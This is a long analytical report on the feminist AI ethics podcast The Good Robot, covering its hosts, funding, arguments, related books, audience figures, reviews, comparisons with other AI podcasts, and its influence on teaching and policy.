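# The Good Robot: the reception and influence of a feminist podcast on AI ethics

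## What The Good Robot is and what it argues

*The Good Robot* is a podcast about feminism and technology, particularly artificial intelligence. Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney, researchers at the University of Cambridge, started it in 2021 and have since published several books on the same subject. They ask their guests what good technology is, whether it is possible, and how feminism can help people work towards it. The show belongs to feminist AI ethics, the study of how AI systems reflect and change power relations, including those of gender, race, class and disability, with the aim of changing those relations.

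### Hosts, home and funding

Drage began her career in financial technology and co-founded an e-commerce company before completing a doctorate at the universities of Bologna and Granada in 2019. She later published a history of women's utopian science fiction. McInerney, who appears in the early episodes under her former surname, Mackereth, wrote her Cambridge doctorate on women's hunger strikes in prisons and immigration detention centres, and now studies anti-Asian racism and AI. *Why technology needs feminism* (Gates Cambridge, 2024), from McInerney's former scholarship programme, dates the podcast's founding to the Covid-19 pandemic. The podcast directory Pod Engine lists its start date as 1 June 2021.

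At that time both hosts held research posts at Cambridge's Centre for Gender Studies and also worked with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the university's AI research centre. The two centres ran a joint Gender and Technology Project from October 2020 to October 2022, according to the Leverhulme Centre, and the podcast was part of it. A donor, Christina Gaw, paid for the project, and the hosts' posts were named after her. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, later took over funding the podcast.

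Cambridge's Department of Politics and International Studies (POLIS), in *The Good Robot Podcast*, describes the project as a collaboration between academia and industry, meant to give AI companies practical tools for more equitable products. The hosts write in The Good Robot's *About Us* that Drage worked on AI ethics problems inside a large technology multinational, which they do not name. These accounts come from the institutions and the hosts themselves, so they are good evidence of who funded the project and what it intended, but poor evidence that any company changed a product as a result.

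### Format, guests and episode count

Most episodes are interviews of about half an hour. In others, which the hosts call "hot takes", they talk to each other. In one from October 2024, they discussed a paper that McInerney had written with the researcher Os Keyes about emotion recognition, software that is supposed to read people's feelings from their faces. They talked about why such tools are scientifically and politically suspect. That episode lasted 26 minutes and another hot take 29, about as long as the interviews. The podcast also has occasional live recordings and short series, such as two episodes in September 2024 on the European Union's AI Act, with guests from the digital rights organisation Access Now and the policy institute AI Now.

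In *The Good Robot Podcast on Gender, Feminism and Technology*, the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies promises a full transcript and a reading list for every episode. Some lists are long; the one for the October 2026 episode with Chelsey Carter, a Yale public health scholar, has about twenty items, mostly research articles.

Drage and McInerney had released 127 episodes of *The Good Robot* by 10 November 2026, an average of about two a month, although the show is still billed as weekly in its standing description. The total combines two sources. The directory Podurama lists the episode of 2 June 2026 as number 120, and the feed of the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies contains seven later ones. Podurama's numbering also matches the show's own hosting page, which had 102 episodes when the newest was that of 1 April 2025, number 102 on Podurama. Rephonic's count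 of 118 was correct in early May 2026, since the newest episode there is number 118, from 5 May. Pod Engine gives 196 for early June, and nothing in the numbered list accounts for the extra 76.

The guests are mostly academics, including well-known theorists such as Rosi Braidotti, Jack Halberstam, Wendy Chun and N. Katherine Hayles. But the hosts have also interviewed Janneke Parrish, whom Apple fired in 2021 and who helped found a solidarity union there, and two campaigners against surveillance technology on British mental health wards. Another guest was Heather Zheng, one of the computer scientists behind Nightshade, a tool that lets artists "poison" the data companies use to train AI. "AI ethics podcast" is a loose description, since whole episodes concern embroidery, dermatology or food law. In 2026 the show turned to community-owned data centres in the spring and disability in the autumn.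 It has also become more of a solo production, with Drage the only host listed in the notes for each of the nine episodes from 19 May to 10 November 2026.

### The argument

The first of three steps in the hosts' argument is that people build their own values and assumptions into the technology they make. In the trailer for The Good Robot, McInerney says that new technologies are often not so new, because they can grow out of much older inequalities. In the second episode, Tenzin Priyadarshi, who heads an ethics centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discussed why self-driving cars from Asia and those from Europe and America prioritise the safety of different road users. These priorities reflect decisions that people in different places have made about whom a car should protect.

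At least one guest may disagree with this first step. Richard Bowman, a researcher at the University of Glasgow who develops open-source microscopes, appeared in April 2026. The show's notes credit him with dismantling the myth that technology is neutral. Rephonic summarises him as saying almost the opposite, that technology itself can be neutral and the moral question is who owns it, who governs it and how people use it. Whichever summary is fairer to Bowman, the hosts' argument loses little if technology itself can be neutral. Even if a microscope is neutral, a clinic that is free to repair and copy it is in a different position from one that must wait for the manufacturer.

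The second step, that nobody can call a technology good without saying for whom, follows on either view. The Centre for Gender Studies calls the phrase "good robot" a provocation, meant to raise the question of whose idea of "good" prevails. Thuy Linh Tu, a professor at New York University, proposed on the show that good technology disperses power and bad technology concentrates it, according to Chartable's summary of the March 2024 episode. The hosts are more pessimistic in The Good Robot's *Hot Take* about their book, where they discuss why good technology is always complicit in something. Their examples include a blood glucose monitor, a water purifier and knitting needles. An interview with Sebastián Lehuedé of King's College London shows how such complicity can arise for anyone who benefits from lithium by owning a battery-powered device. He described how lithium extraction, which consumes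 a great deal of water, affects the people who live in Chile's Atacama desert.

Feminism comes in at the third step, as a way of asking the question. In the trailer, Drage defines it broadly as a "common sense response" to the killing, violence and discrimination that follow from imbalances of power. *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) turns the same concern into working principles. It takes seven principles for examining and challenging unequal power in data science, restates them for AI research, and proposes two more, on environmental impact and consent. D'Ignazio has been a guest on the podcast. In A+ Alliance's *Feminist AI*, feminist AI instead means a kind of product, "pro-social" AI with inclusion at the core of its design. That usage assumes somebody has already decided to build a system, whereas Drage and McInerney's questions may lead to the conclusion that nobody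 should build it.

This third step is the weakest, because economists and human rights lawyers can also ask who gains and who loses. The guests from Access Now, for example, approached the AI Act largely in terms of rights. The hosts respond by keeping the definition wide and encouraging guests to supply their own. Few serious questions about power would fall outside such a wide definition, which makes the claim easy to accept but hard to test, so anything distinctive about the approach has to be shown in particular cases.

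In the third episode, Priya Goswami, who campaigns against female genital cutting and founded the AI-powered app Mumkin, told the hosts why she regards an app's "users" as participants whose privacy and safety must not be compromised. The choice of word affects the design, because a company that thinks of people as users will naturally count them and collect data about them. Goswami was thinking about what a person risks by opening an app on a subject that families may keep secret. For that person, a leak could do more harm than the app does good. She asked the same questions as the hosts (who made this, for whom, and who bears the danger), and they led to a requirement specific enough to check whether a developer has met it. Data protection law could lead to the same requirement, but Goswami reached it from knowing the people concerned, which is a fair example of what the show means by feminist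 knowledge.

The project's critical stance is to ask who builds a technology, who gains from it and whom it harms before accepting that it is good or inevitable. The hosts do not see this as hostility to technology. Drage says in the trailer that they want to help listeners find a path between naive optimism and fearful pessimism, and she promises accounts of people doing better work as well as of harm. *The Good Robot Podcast*, an entry in the GCD Community Resources List on a University of the Arts London blog, focuses mainly on the first step of the show's argument, its challenge to the idea that technology is separate from human values.

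### The 2024 collection

Drage and McInerney put their question to a wider group in the book *The Good Robot: Why Technology Needs Feminism*, which Bloomsbury Academic published on 22 February 2024. It contains 46 illustrations and 22 short essays by 24 writers, many of them guests of the podcast. Each contributor had to complete the sentence "good technology is...". The editors complete it with "feminist" in the title of their introduction.

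The essays fall into five parts: relations, systems, designs, visions and rebellions. An engineering team could act on some of the answers. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, writes that good technology is inclusive. David Adelani of University College London calls it participatory, and Meryl Alper of Northeastern University asks for technology that is accessible and "not just 'good enough'". Ranjit Singh, of the research institute Data & Society, wants it to be slow to scale, and Goswami writes about the need for an emergency exit door. Other essays broaden the group whose good counts. Hayles chooses the word "biophilic", Braidotti "earthly", and Sneha Revanur, president of the youth organisation Encode Justice, "intergenerational".

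The book also includes contributors from industry. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google Research wrote the opening essay, on technology as cooperative. Soraj Hongladarom of Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok holds that good technology is possible under certain conditions. The tone changes in the final part, where D'Ignazio writes that good technology challenges power, Kate Chandler of Georgetown University writes that it subverts militarism, and Halberstam, in the last essay, writes that it is a fantasy.

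Mitchell's and Halberstam's answers differ in kind. If good technology means inclusive technology, exclusion is a fault that people can try to repair. But no repair will produce good technology if it is a fantasy, and stepping away from technology may then be sensible. The editors acknowledge this split on The Good Robot's website, saying that some contributors aim for more inclusive AI, while others aim to step back from new technologies altogether and get off social media.

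The difference matters in practice. In March 2024 the hosts interviewed Darren Byler about China's surveillance of Uyghur Muslims. If engineers made a face recognition system more accurate for Uyghur faces, they would correct a bias but make life worse for the people under surveillance. The collection therefore offers no single test to apply to a new product. Its contributors share the question, and the editors present their answers as a "constellation of ideas" without making them agree.

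### The related books

Three other books belong to the same body of work. *Feminist AI* (Oxford University Press, 2023) is an academic collection of 21 chapters that Drage and McInerney edited with Jude Browne and Stephen Cave as an output of the Gender and Technology Project. Its subjects range from the history of the programming language Logo to a case against predictive policing. Johnson (2025), in a review also titled *Feminist AI*, finds that a shared sensitivity to power, drawn from critical theory, unites the chapters. The other two books are for general readers. Drage (2026), in *What If We Got AI Right?* (Profile Books, 16 July 2026), argues that a fixation on utopia or apocalypse hinders reform of an industry with real problems, and calls for feminism, reparative justice and climate politics to enter the debate. *Reprogram* (Princeton University Press), by McInerney and Drage, profiles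 people who are already trying to change the industry, from computer scientists who program beyond the gender binary to union members who stand up to large technology companies. It appears to be out, since the Finnish bookseller Suomalainen lists it as in stock, but the listing gives no publication date.

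## Audience size, listener ratings and rank among AI podcasts

### Downloads

Only two download totals for The Good Robot seem to be public, and both are old. In an undated notice, the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies congratulated the hosts on their 10,000th download. The Centre used McInerney's former surname and described both hosts as holding the posts named after Christina Gaw, so they probably reached the milestone between the podcast's launch in June 2021 and the end of the Gender and Technology Project in October 2022. On 22 February 2024, the day the essay collection came out, Gates Cambridge reported over 55,000 downloads across more than 30 countries.

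The recommendation site Upcarta lists 82 episodes up to 26 March 2024. At least three appeared after 22 February, so the 55,000 downloads cover roughly 80 episodes, a mean of about 690 each. That is a good result for a university podcast. *Academic Podcasting*, a guide by Hernandes, McInerney and Drage that the show published in September 2024, cites I. M. Cook's interviews with 101 academic podcasters, most of whom reported 200 to 700 downloads per episode. The comparison is loose, because a few popular episodes can raise a mean, and Cook's interviewees may have counted over shorter periods.

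A download is one request for an audio file, so 690 is not the size of the audience. The same total could come from about 690 people who downloaded every episode or from 55,000 people who each tried one. Podcast apps also download new episodes automatically, and some are never played. But the hosting service's count leaves out YouTube, where Hernandes and colleagues report hundreds of additional plays for the video versions.

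The figure is also nearly three years out of date, and the show has since released almost fifty more episodes. Hernandes and colleagues give later trends, but only as percentages of a total they do not state. Monthly downloads grew from the launch to a peak in June 2024, while the average for new episodes rose only modestly. Older episodes accounted for 57.5% of downloads in that peak month. In July, when the hosts released one episode instead of two, downloads of older episodes fell by more than half, and they stayed low in August, when nothing new came out. According to the guide, a new release reminds people the show exists. If that still holds, the break between 30 June and 1 September 2026 will also have reduced the show's audience, at least for the summer.

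The podcast had listeners in more than 30 countries, but most downloads came from three: the United Kingdom (about 32%), the United States (20%) and Germany (7%). Africa and South America accounted for about 1% each, or some 550 of 55,000 downloads. The hosts often discuss people in those regions, but in English, and the guide names language as a likely barrier. The American share was rising, and for the five newest episodes in early September 2024 it was 27%, almost level with the British 29%. The guide attributes the rise to advice from a consultancy, which included swapping advertisements with other podcasts.

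### Ratings and reviews

Chartable showed an average of 4.9 stars from 42 ratings in about November 2024, a date estimated from the newest episodes on its page. Pod Engine showed 4.7 from 62 ratings in early June 2026. Rephonic showed the same average from 118 ratings that spring. Its count is probably higher because it pools ratings from several apps, including Spotify and Apple Podcasts. The three samples must overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The drop from 4.9 to 4.7 means little, because changing three of 62 ratings from five stars to one would lower the average by about 0.2.

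Written reviews are fewer still, with three on Chartable, all from 2023. A listener in Spain praised the hosts, the guests and the coverage of AI's benefits and drawbacks. A British listener left a line of general praise and a remark about how Drage sounds. The third, a hostile review from Britain dated 22 November 2023, is titled "what a load of twaddle". The reviewer found the show hard to listen to, stopped listening after ten minutes and added that this was only a personal opinion.

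Rephonic shows those three reviews and two more. The most informative of the five comes from a scholar in Norway, who finds research through the podcast and values it for countering hype without simply rejecting the technology. The other is a one-star review from Germany, headed "so wrong", whose single sentence is about the MAGA movement and does not mention any episode or argument. Two of the five written reviews are hostile, a far worse ratio than the star average would suggest, but neither gives a reason that the hosts could answer.

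The ratings come from people who chose both to listen to the podcast and to rate it. Most people who dislike a show stop listening without leaving a score, so one would expect a high average for almost any podcast with a loyal following. The ratings are decent evidence that some listeners like The Good Robot very much, but they don't measure what share of listeners do.

The show's own listener survey has the same problem, but worse. The team advertised it on social media, in newsletters and in episodes, and 30 people replied. All 30 gave scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 both for how informative the show was and for how likely they were to recommend it. Nineteen identified as female and six as male, and 27 were between 25 and 44. Fourteen were educators and ten were students. Their suggestions are more useful than their scores, since even these admirers wanted more practical cases and more voices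 from outside the English-speaking world. One respondent reads the transcripts because of limited English, and so may not be counted in the download figures.

### Chart positions

Promotional descriptions of the show emphasize its rank. Gates Cambridge wrote in 2024 that it was among the top 100 technology podcasts in numerous countries, and The Speakers Agency's *Eleanor Drage AI ethics keynote speaker* puts it in the "top 5% globally" without giving a source. The top 5% of the three million podcasts in Rephonic's database would be 150,000 shows.

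MyPodcastData's *Apple Podcast Rankings* (2025), which copies Apple's charts, lists The Good Robot at number 30 in the British technology chart. The page is dated 3 August 2025, which is consistent with its count of 105 episodes, since the show had reached 102 that April. But the position was part of a short spike. In MyPodcastData's history of the show, the British positions recorded between late April and early June range from 71 to 99, followed by 30, 25 and 31 on three consecutive days in August. The cause of the jump is unclear. The only other country in that history is France, where the show reached 99 for a day in June. In spring 2026, Rephonic's only chart entry for the show was number 149 in Colombia.

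Chart rank is a poor guide to audience size. It compares shows within one country, one category and one app, and it reflects recent activity more than an audience built up over years. In the August 2025 chart, *About Intelligence*, a podcast with six episodes, ranked one place above the BBC World Service's *Tech Life*, which had 314. Apple's app also accounted for only about 35% of The Good Robot's listeners in 2024.

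The Good Robot is not among the named shows in Pod Engine's *Top 50 Technology Podcasts on Spotify in the UK* (2026), dated 1 December. Four of the fifty rows have no name, so the show is probably absent from the chart, but this is not certain. Its absence would not prove a decline since 2025, because MyPodcastData had no Spotify ranking for it then either. Spotify bases its charts on what it calls "listening behaviour and engagement", and Pod Engine notes that the number one show on 1 December had a smaller estimated audience than number two.

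### Comparison with other podcasts

Four established shows make useful comparisons. *Your Undivided Attention* comes from the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit. *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* is by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. The *80,000 Hours Podcast* belongs to a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. AXRP, the *AI X-risk Research Podcast*, is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

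The chart positions below all come from MyPodcastData's page for 3 August 2025, so they can be compared fairly. The audience figures can't be compared directly, because two are the shows' own claims, given in Apple Podcasts' *Your Undivided Attention* and 80,000 Hours' *Changes to the 80k podcast*, and Castbox's *AXRP* covers only one app.

| Podcast | Apple UK technology chart, 3 August 2025 | Public audience figure |
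|---|---|---|
| Your Undivided Attention | 26 | More than 20 million downloads (October 2024) |
| The Good Robot | 30 | More than 55,000 downloads (February 2024) |
| Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 | 78 | None found |
| AXRP | Outside the top 100 | 82 subscribers on Castbox (February 2026) |
| 80,000 Hours Podcast | Not in this chart | About 127,000 subscribers on three platforms (November 2025) |

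The first two rows show most clearly that chart rank is a poor guide to audience size. The shows were four places apart in the chart, but one show's claimed downloads were more than 350 times the other's. The gap in ratings was smaller. *Your Undivided Attention* had 186 ratings on Apple's British store in October 2024, and a few weeks later Chartable listed 42 for The Good Robot, drawn from more than one country.

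AXRP is probably the closest to The Good Robot in scale, though the evidence is thin. Rephonic's *AXRP* listed it at 208th in the British technology chart in about April 2024. It has 82 subscribers on Castbox, compared with 7,523 for the larger Your Undivided Attention, according to Castbox's *Your Undivided Attention*. The 80,000 Hours Podcast is missing from the technology chart because Apple ranks it under education, according to Rephonic's *80,000 Hours Podcast*.

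Part of the gap comes from resources. 80,000 Hours planned to expand its podcast team to ten staff through hiring in late 2025 and early 2026, according to its *Half-year update*. The notes in The Good Robot's feed for autumn 2026 credit one host and one editor. The formats also differ. Play Podcasts' *80,000 Hours Podcast* gives a median episode length of two hours and twenty minutes, long enough for four episodes of The Good Robot. *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* began as a live stream in which the hosts separate "science from bloviation", in the words of *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where Hanna is director of research.

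The larger difference between the shows is their main concern. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, talks to researchers about their papers and asks how the work might reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. His guests have included Jan Leike on aligning AI systems more capable than people and Neel Nanda on the inner workings of neural networks. 80,000 Hours expects about 80% of its episodes to be about AI, because its staff see the transition to very powerful AI as their best chance to improve the long-run future. Both shows belong to AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially loss of control and catastrophic misuse.

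The Center for Humane Technology's *Your Undivided Attention* is harder to classify. In one episode, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, argues that governments must contain AI. In another, listed on Metacast, the philosopher Michael Sandel discusses whether people will share in the prosperity that AI brings, which could easily be a topic on *The Good Robot*.

Bender and Hanna are the closest to Drage and McInerney in outlook, and Rephonic lists their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, among those that share The Good Robot's audience. They were guests on The Good Robot in February 2024 and argued that people should stop using the term "AI". They are also more combative than Drage and McInerney. The notes for their episode of 16 November 2026, on their podcast's feed page, attack both AI's boosters and "AI safety" grifters. The Good Robot gives more time to people building alternatives,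 such as repairable microscopes and community-owned data centres.

Podcasts about gender equality and the 80,000 Hours podcast both have trouble reaching people who do not already agree with them. Hernandes and colleagues warn that podcasts about gender equality risk "preaching to the converted". Under the 80,000 Hours announcement, one commenter said they had recommended the podcast to dozens of people before it turned to AI, but to nobody since. Another called it niche listening for people already convinced that AI matters. A team member agreed that the show might have become too narrow.

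80,000 Hours has some evidence that its podcast influenced what people chose to work on. In a 2023 survey by the funder Open Philanthropy about what had drawn people to work on global catastrophic risks, 45% of those whom 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced said the podcast was an important part of that influence. The respondents were already interested in such work, but they were asked what had changed their course. The Good Robot lacks this kind of evidence because the scores in its survey measure satisfaction.

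A much bigger newcomer, *Machine Gods*, arrived in October 2026. NPR (2026), the American public broadcaster, announced it as a twice-weekly, video-first show by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, who previously made *Hard Fork* for The New York Times. By 1 December it was number 13 in Spotify's British technology chart. According to Newsroom America's *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), the hosts see the AI debate as running from sceptics such as Bender and Gary Marcus, who argue that flaws in large language models will keep them from reaching anything like superintelligence, to accelerationists, who want the government to advance and spread the technology as fast as possible. Roose and Newton call their own position between the two "AI realism". They promise to take warnings of catastrophe from AI company employees seriously,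 but say they have always resisted being "doomer journalists".

The Good Robot does not fit on that line, because its hosts ask who gains from a technology and whom it harms, and that question applies whether or not language models ever reach superintelligence. AXRP does not fit well either, since a person can expect enormously capable AI and want it built slowly. Still, *Machine Gods* and The Good Robot describe themselves in similar terms. Roose complains that most coverage is "either cheerleading or doomsaying", much as Drage promised a path between optimism and pessimism in the 2021 trailer, and Newton and Roose also insist that nothing about AI is inevitable. The Good Robot therefore stands out more for its guests than for its claim to avoid both hype and doom. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) lists researchers, executives and entrepreneurs as the people *Machine Gods* intends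 to interview, while in the same autumn Drage was talking to anthropologists and disability scholars about wheelchair users in Russian cities and devices that help people with motor neurone disease to communicate.

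## Academic reviews and use in teaching, practice and policy

Reviews, reading lists and press articles can show how people used the podcast, which download counts cannot, but only if they concern the podcast and not its hosts' other work. Drage and McInerney also publish research, work with companies and appear on other programmes, and their biographies mention this work alongside the podcast.

One way to separate the podcast's influence from that of its makers is to ask whether something would have happened if they had never made the show. The podcast led to it if it would not have happened otherwise, and may still have publicised it to people who would have missed it if it would have happened anyway. If the podcast did neither, the only connection is that the same people made both.

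### The 2024 collection and *Feminist AI*

In the podcast's episode on the essay collection's release, McInerney said the book "very much was born out of our podcast", and Gates Cambridge also describes it as based on the show. Good reviews of the collection would therefore reflect well on the podcast.

Only one independent review of the book seems to be on record. It appeared in *Choice*, an American magazine whose short reviews help college libraries decide what to buy. The publisher, Bloomsbury Academic, chose one sentence to quote, which calls the book "a marvelous collection" and otherwise only gives the number of essays and their origin in the podcast. The quotation is evidence that the reviewer liked the book, but not of what they liked or whether they had reservations.

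Academic journals seem not to have reviewed the collection, perhaps partly because of its format. It has 22 essays and an introduction in 224 pages, so the average piece runs to fewer than ten pages, including pictures, and journals tend to prefer books with new research or one long argument. The collection's most debatable feature, its contributors' disagreement about whether good technology is possible at all, has therefore gone largely unexamined. A serious reviewer would probably have asked whether this disagreement makes the book richer or leaves it without a position.

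*Feminist AI*, a separate book, has had fuller reviews. Nine of the collection's 24 writers also contributed to it, including Hayles, Mitchell and D'Ignazio. Johnson, a scholar at Linköping University in Sweden, reviewed it for *Tecnoscienza*, an Italian journal of science and technology studies, and called it "a true tour de force". Johnson praised the range of contributors, who include computer scientists, community activists and artists as well as humanities academics. Many of them co-wrote their chapters, which is unusual in the humanities, and Johnson also praised them for treating AI as part of a longer history.

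Johnson's best example of that history is physiognomy, the practice of sorting people into types by their appearance. In one chapter Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Alexander Todorov trace its return in AI, and in another Michele Elam writes about art and race. Johnson values the two chapters because they connect past racial classification, which scholars outside AI had long criticised, with the sudden urge to classify people again now that image recognition makes it easy. Readers who know only the recent technology could fail to recognise that such classification repeats an old error.

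Johnson's main complaint in the review is that readers could at first get only three of the 21 chapters for free, though Johnson acknowledges that Oxford University Press has since made all of them free. Johnson also hopes that the word "feminist" in the title will not deter colleagues who ought to read the book but think feminist theory has nothing to do with their work. The podcasters have a similar worry about preaching to the converted.

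Kimberlyn Harrison's review, in the University of Texas publication *E3W*, is at least as warm. Harrison sorts the chapters into three kinds of work:

- histories, such as a study of how culture has pictured the AI engineer over the past century;
- critiques of present systems, including predictive policing and digital job interviews;
- proposals for something else, among them a future in which African women fully control their personal data.

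Harrison compares the book's potential reach with that of Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* and Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, two well-known books on racism in technology. The review contains no real criticism. Harrison comes closest by noting that the editors did not arrange the chapters by method, and makes up for this by grouping them in the review.

Two favourable reviews are good evidence that the book works for readers who already value critical theory, but weaker evidence that its arguments would withstand a hostile reading. Johnson reports that Judy Wajcman and Erin Young reject the idea of an "objective" measure of fairness, which many attempts to reduce bias in AI depend on. A computer scientist who designs such measures would want to know how an employer should then compare two hiring systems when one rejects far more women. The chapter may have an answer, but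 neither reviewer pursues the question.

Neither reviewer of *Feminist AI* mentions the podcast. The book and the podcast both came out of Cambridge's Gender and Technology Project, and nothing suggests that the book would not have existed without the podcast. They share two editors and many contributors, so praise for the book is some evidence about the people around the podcast, but little about the podcast itself.

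### The two 2026 books

Most of the public comment on Drage's *What If We Got AI Right?* consists of endorsements, the praise that a publisher gathers to promote a book. Profile Books, the publisher of Drage's book, quotes six named people:

| Endorser | Known as | Earlier work with Drage |
|---|---|---|
| Margaret Mitchell | Chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face | Wrote for the 2024 collection and *Feminist AI* |
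| N. Katherine Hayles | Literary theorist | Wrote for the 2024 collection and *Feminist AI* |
| Carole Cadwalladr | Investigative journalist | Drage makes TikTok videos for her campaign group |
| Sandi Toksvig | Broadcaster and comedian | None found |
| James Muldoon | Author of *Love Machines* | None found |
| Sarah Housley | Author of *Designing Hope* | None found |

The University of Cambridge's profile *Eleanor Drage* connects her with Cadwalladr, describing her as a TikToker for the data rights channel of Cadwalladr's group, All The Citizens. At least half of the six endorsers had worked with the author or published under her editorship, and none was writing as a critic. Such ties are normal in publishing, and Mitchell and Hayles know the subject well. A seventh quotation, from Bloomberg, thanks Drage for being a role model and has no bearing on the book.

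The bookseller Mr B's Emporium also quotes three lines from the press. The one from *New Scientist* follows the publisher's description point by point in nearly the same words, so the magazine was probably announcing the book rather than assessing it. *ELLE* repeats the publisher's list of what the debate needs, adding ethics and regulation, but also gives the opinion that Drage is well placed to argue for AI as a net positive. The *Mail on Sunday* called the book "stimulating" and picked out its claim that the unfettered pursuit of profit is what makes AI dangerous. This line gives the clearest evidence of the three that the reviewer had read the book. The praise is a little surprising, because a conservative newspaper might not be expected to support a feminist critique of the profit motive.

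At least one review has been more critical. *What If We Got AI Right? by Eleanor Drage review*, a notice from the German AI news service AInauten, summarises a piece from an unnamed outlet. According to the summary, the book is ambitious but "falls short of its promise to provide meaningful answers". The reviewer also explains that when Drage says people should recognise AI's "humanity", she means that people make it, in quartz mines, microchip factories and data-labelling centres, not that AI is a person.

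Separately from the reviewer, AInauten's staff think the book is useful to anyone who buys AI for a company. They think buyers can negotiate better with vendors if they understand that "the cloud" is somebody else's computer and that a "hallucination" is an error. They too expect the book to disappoint readers who want concrete steps.

Cadwalladr, by contrast, praises the book for proposing ways to shift power back to the people. The two judgments may be compatible. Mitchell describes the book as an account of people already doing something about corporate power, and a reader could admire those people and still not learn what a government or a company should do next. The critical review deserves more weight than any single endorsement, since endorsements are chosen to sell copies, but the public record used here includes only a two-sentence summary of it.

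*Reprogram* seems to have no published reviews yet. The Futures Podcast, which advertised a public event with both hosts before the book came out, gives its full title as *Reprogram: Why Big Tech is Broken and How Feminism Can Fix It*. According to the publisher's description on booksellers' sites, McInerney and Drage start with discrimination in the AI workforce and "feminized" assistants such as Siri and Alexa, then turn to people with better ideas.

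The podcast's hosts wrote both 2026 books. The show may also have supplied ideas or people to write about, but the publishers do not trace either book to it in their descriptions, whereas McInerney did trace the 2024 collection to it.

### Teaching

The most direct account of someone learning from the podcast is in the GCD Community Resources List, on a University of the Arts London blog, where a contributor describes two episodes. One of them, "The Curse of Online Beauty Culture", is about how AI and social media filters push beauty ideals towards a very feminine, European-looking template. The contributor writes that it informed their view of how "palatable" femininity has to be, of how technology shapes ideas about race, and of the pressure on young girls to conform.

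The contributor took two objections to emotion recognition software from the other episode, "Does AI Know How You Feel?". The first is that AI cannot read the emotional shifts in people's faces and voices. The second is that the technology typically relies on data centred on men. Better data might fix the second problem, but if the first objection is right, the software would still be wrong even with a perfectly balanced dataset.

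Judging by its subject, the episode is probably the hosts' October 2024 conversation about the paper by McInerney and Os Keyes. If so, the podcast brought existing research to someone at an arts university who might never have read an academic paper on the subject. A single blog entry is minor, but the contributor names specific ideas and says where they came from.

However, the list only recommends the episodes and includes no record of a teacher assigning either one to a class. A syllabus would be stronger evidence, because a lecturer who assigns an episode sends a whole group of students to it, often for several years. Many universities keep their reading lists behind a login, so assignments like this could be fairly common but leave little public trace. The show's short episodes, transcripts and reading lists would suit teaching well.

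The Good Robot team has also planned teaching services and educational programmes drawn from the podcast. Its website lists Nomisha Kurian, a Cambridge education researcher, as a Youth Inclusion Consultant working with the hosts on these plans. Kurian had previously designed and delivered interventions for 286 low-income and state-school students to widen access to higher education. The website text still describes a book due in September 2023 as "upcoming", so the plan is more than three years old. The text mentions no school, course or number of pupils, and the programmes have yet to be documented. If they did go ahead, they would be among the best evidence of the podcast's influence.

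*Feminist AI* has a clearer recommendation for classroom use. Johnson picks out four chapters as useful for teaching: one on physiognomy, one on art and race, Jennifer Rhee's on digital assistants and care work, and Jude Browne's on structural injustice. Johnson adds that free access matters because less privileged institutions and students often cannot use a text they have to pay for. Drage and McInerney edited all four chapters but wrote none of them, so only part of the credit belongs to the hosts, and hardly any to the podcast.

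### AI researchers and journalists

The podcast can reach people who build AI systems through AIhub, a website run by the Association for the Understanding of Artificial Intelligence that publishes news and interviews about AI research. The show has its own contributor page there, and the site's editors post individual episodes. In February 2026 they posted one with Beryl Pong, who leads the Centre for Drones and Culture at Cambridge. Pong trained in English literature and studies drones much as a critic reads a text, asking how their form affects political power and everyday life. She discussed their humanitarian uses, the ethical problems of flying them in civilian settings, and drone light shows as a new kind of cultural expression.

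AIhub's post consists of a summary, a biography of the guest, and links to the episode, transcript and reading list, so it is closer to a notice than a full republication. It is valuable because the site also carries listings of machine learning seminars and interviews with reinforcement learning researchers, and someone who comes for those might try an episode on what makes a drone "good". People outside Cambridge chose to share the podcast itself, which is real uptake, but AIhub gives no figure for how many readers followed the links, and nobody has reported changing a research project after listening.

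Both hosts have been guests on *The Machine Ethics Podcast*, an interview show about AI and society, and Drage has appeared on the popular comedy podcast *The Guilty Feminist*. It is unclear whether their own podcast led to these invitations. Producers may have liked an episode, or may have wanted Cambridge researchers who speak well. In either case, the appearances publicise the podcast rather than show its influence.

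Newspapers and broadcasters have covered the hosts' research more than the podcast. The Good Robot's biography of McInerney lists coverage of her work on AI hiring tools by the BBC, *Forbes*, *The Register* and the *Daily Mail*, among others, and of her work on how films portray AI scientists by outlets including *The Guardian* and *The Telegraph*. It lists no article about the podcast. The team had good reason to include one, so the show had probably received little press coverage when they wrote the page, around 2023.

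The best-known piece of that research is the hiring study, which Drage and McInerney published in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* in 2022. They examined the claim that AI can make recruitment fairer by assessing candidates without regard to race or gender. Some vendors sold software that inferred a candidate's personality from a video interview. Drage and McInerney argued that a program cannot simply remove race and gender from an assessment, because they also affect how people speak and present themselves, and how employers have come to picture a good employee. A system that learns from a company's past choices can reproduce that picture even without data on a candidate's gender.

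They also worked with Cambridge computer science students on a demonstration program that scored personality from an image of a face. Changing the lighting, the background or the person's clothes changed the score, even though none of these affects personality. Employers can run this simple check on a commercial product before buying it, though the demonstration does not prove that every such product fails in the same way.

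The study came out more than a year after the podcast began, but it was part of the hosts' academic jobs, and they would very likely have done it without the show. The available evidence shows no connection between the two beyond their shared authors. The study may even have brought listeners to the podcast, if some people who heard about it on the BBC looked up its authors.

### Policy

Drage's work on the European Union's AI Act is also separate from the podcast. The University of Cambridge lists her as principal investigator of the Ammagamma project, which helps companies respond to the Act, and mentions the podcast separately. Because these companies have legal duties to meet, the project could affect how they build or document their systems even if nobody there has heard an episode. At most, the podcast publicised the subject through its two episodes on the Act in September 2024.

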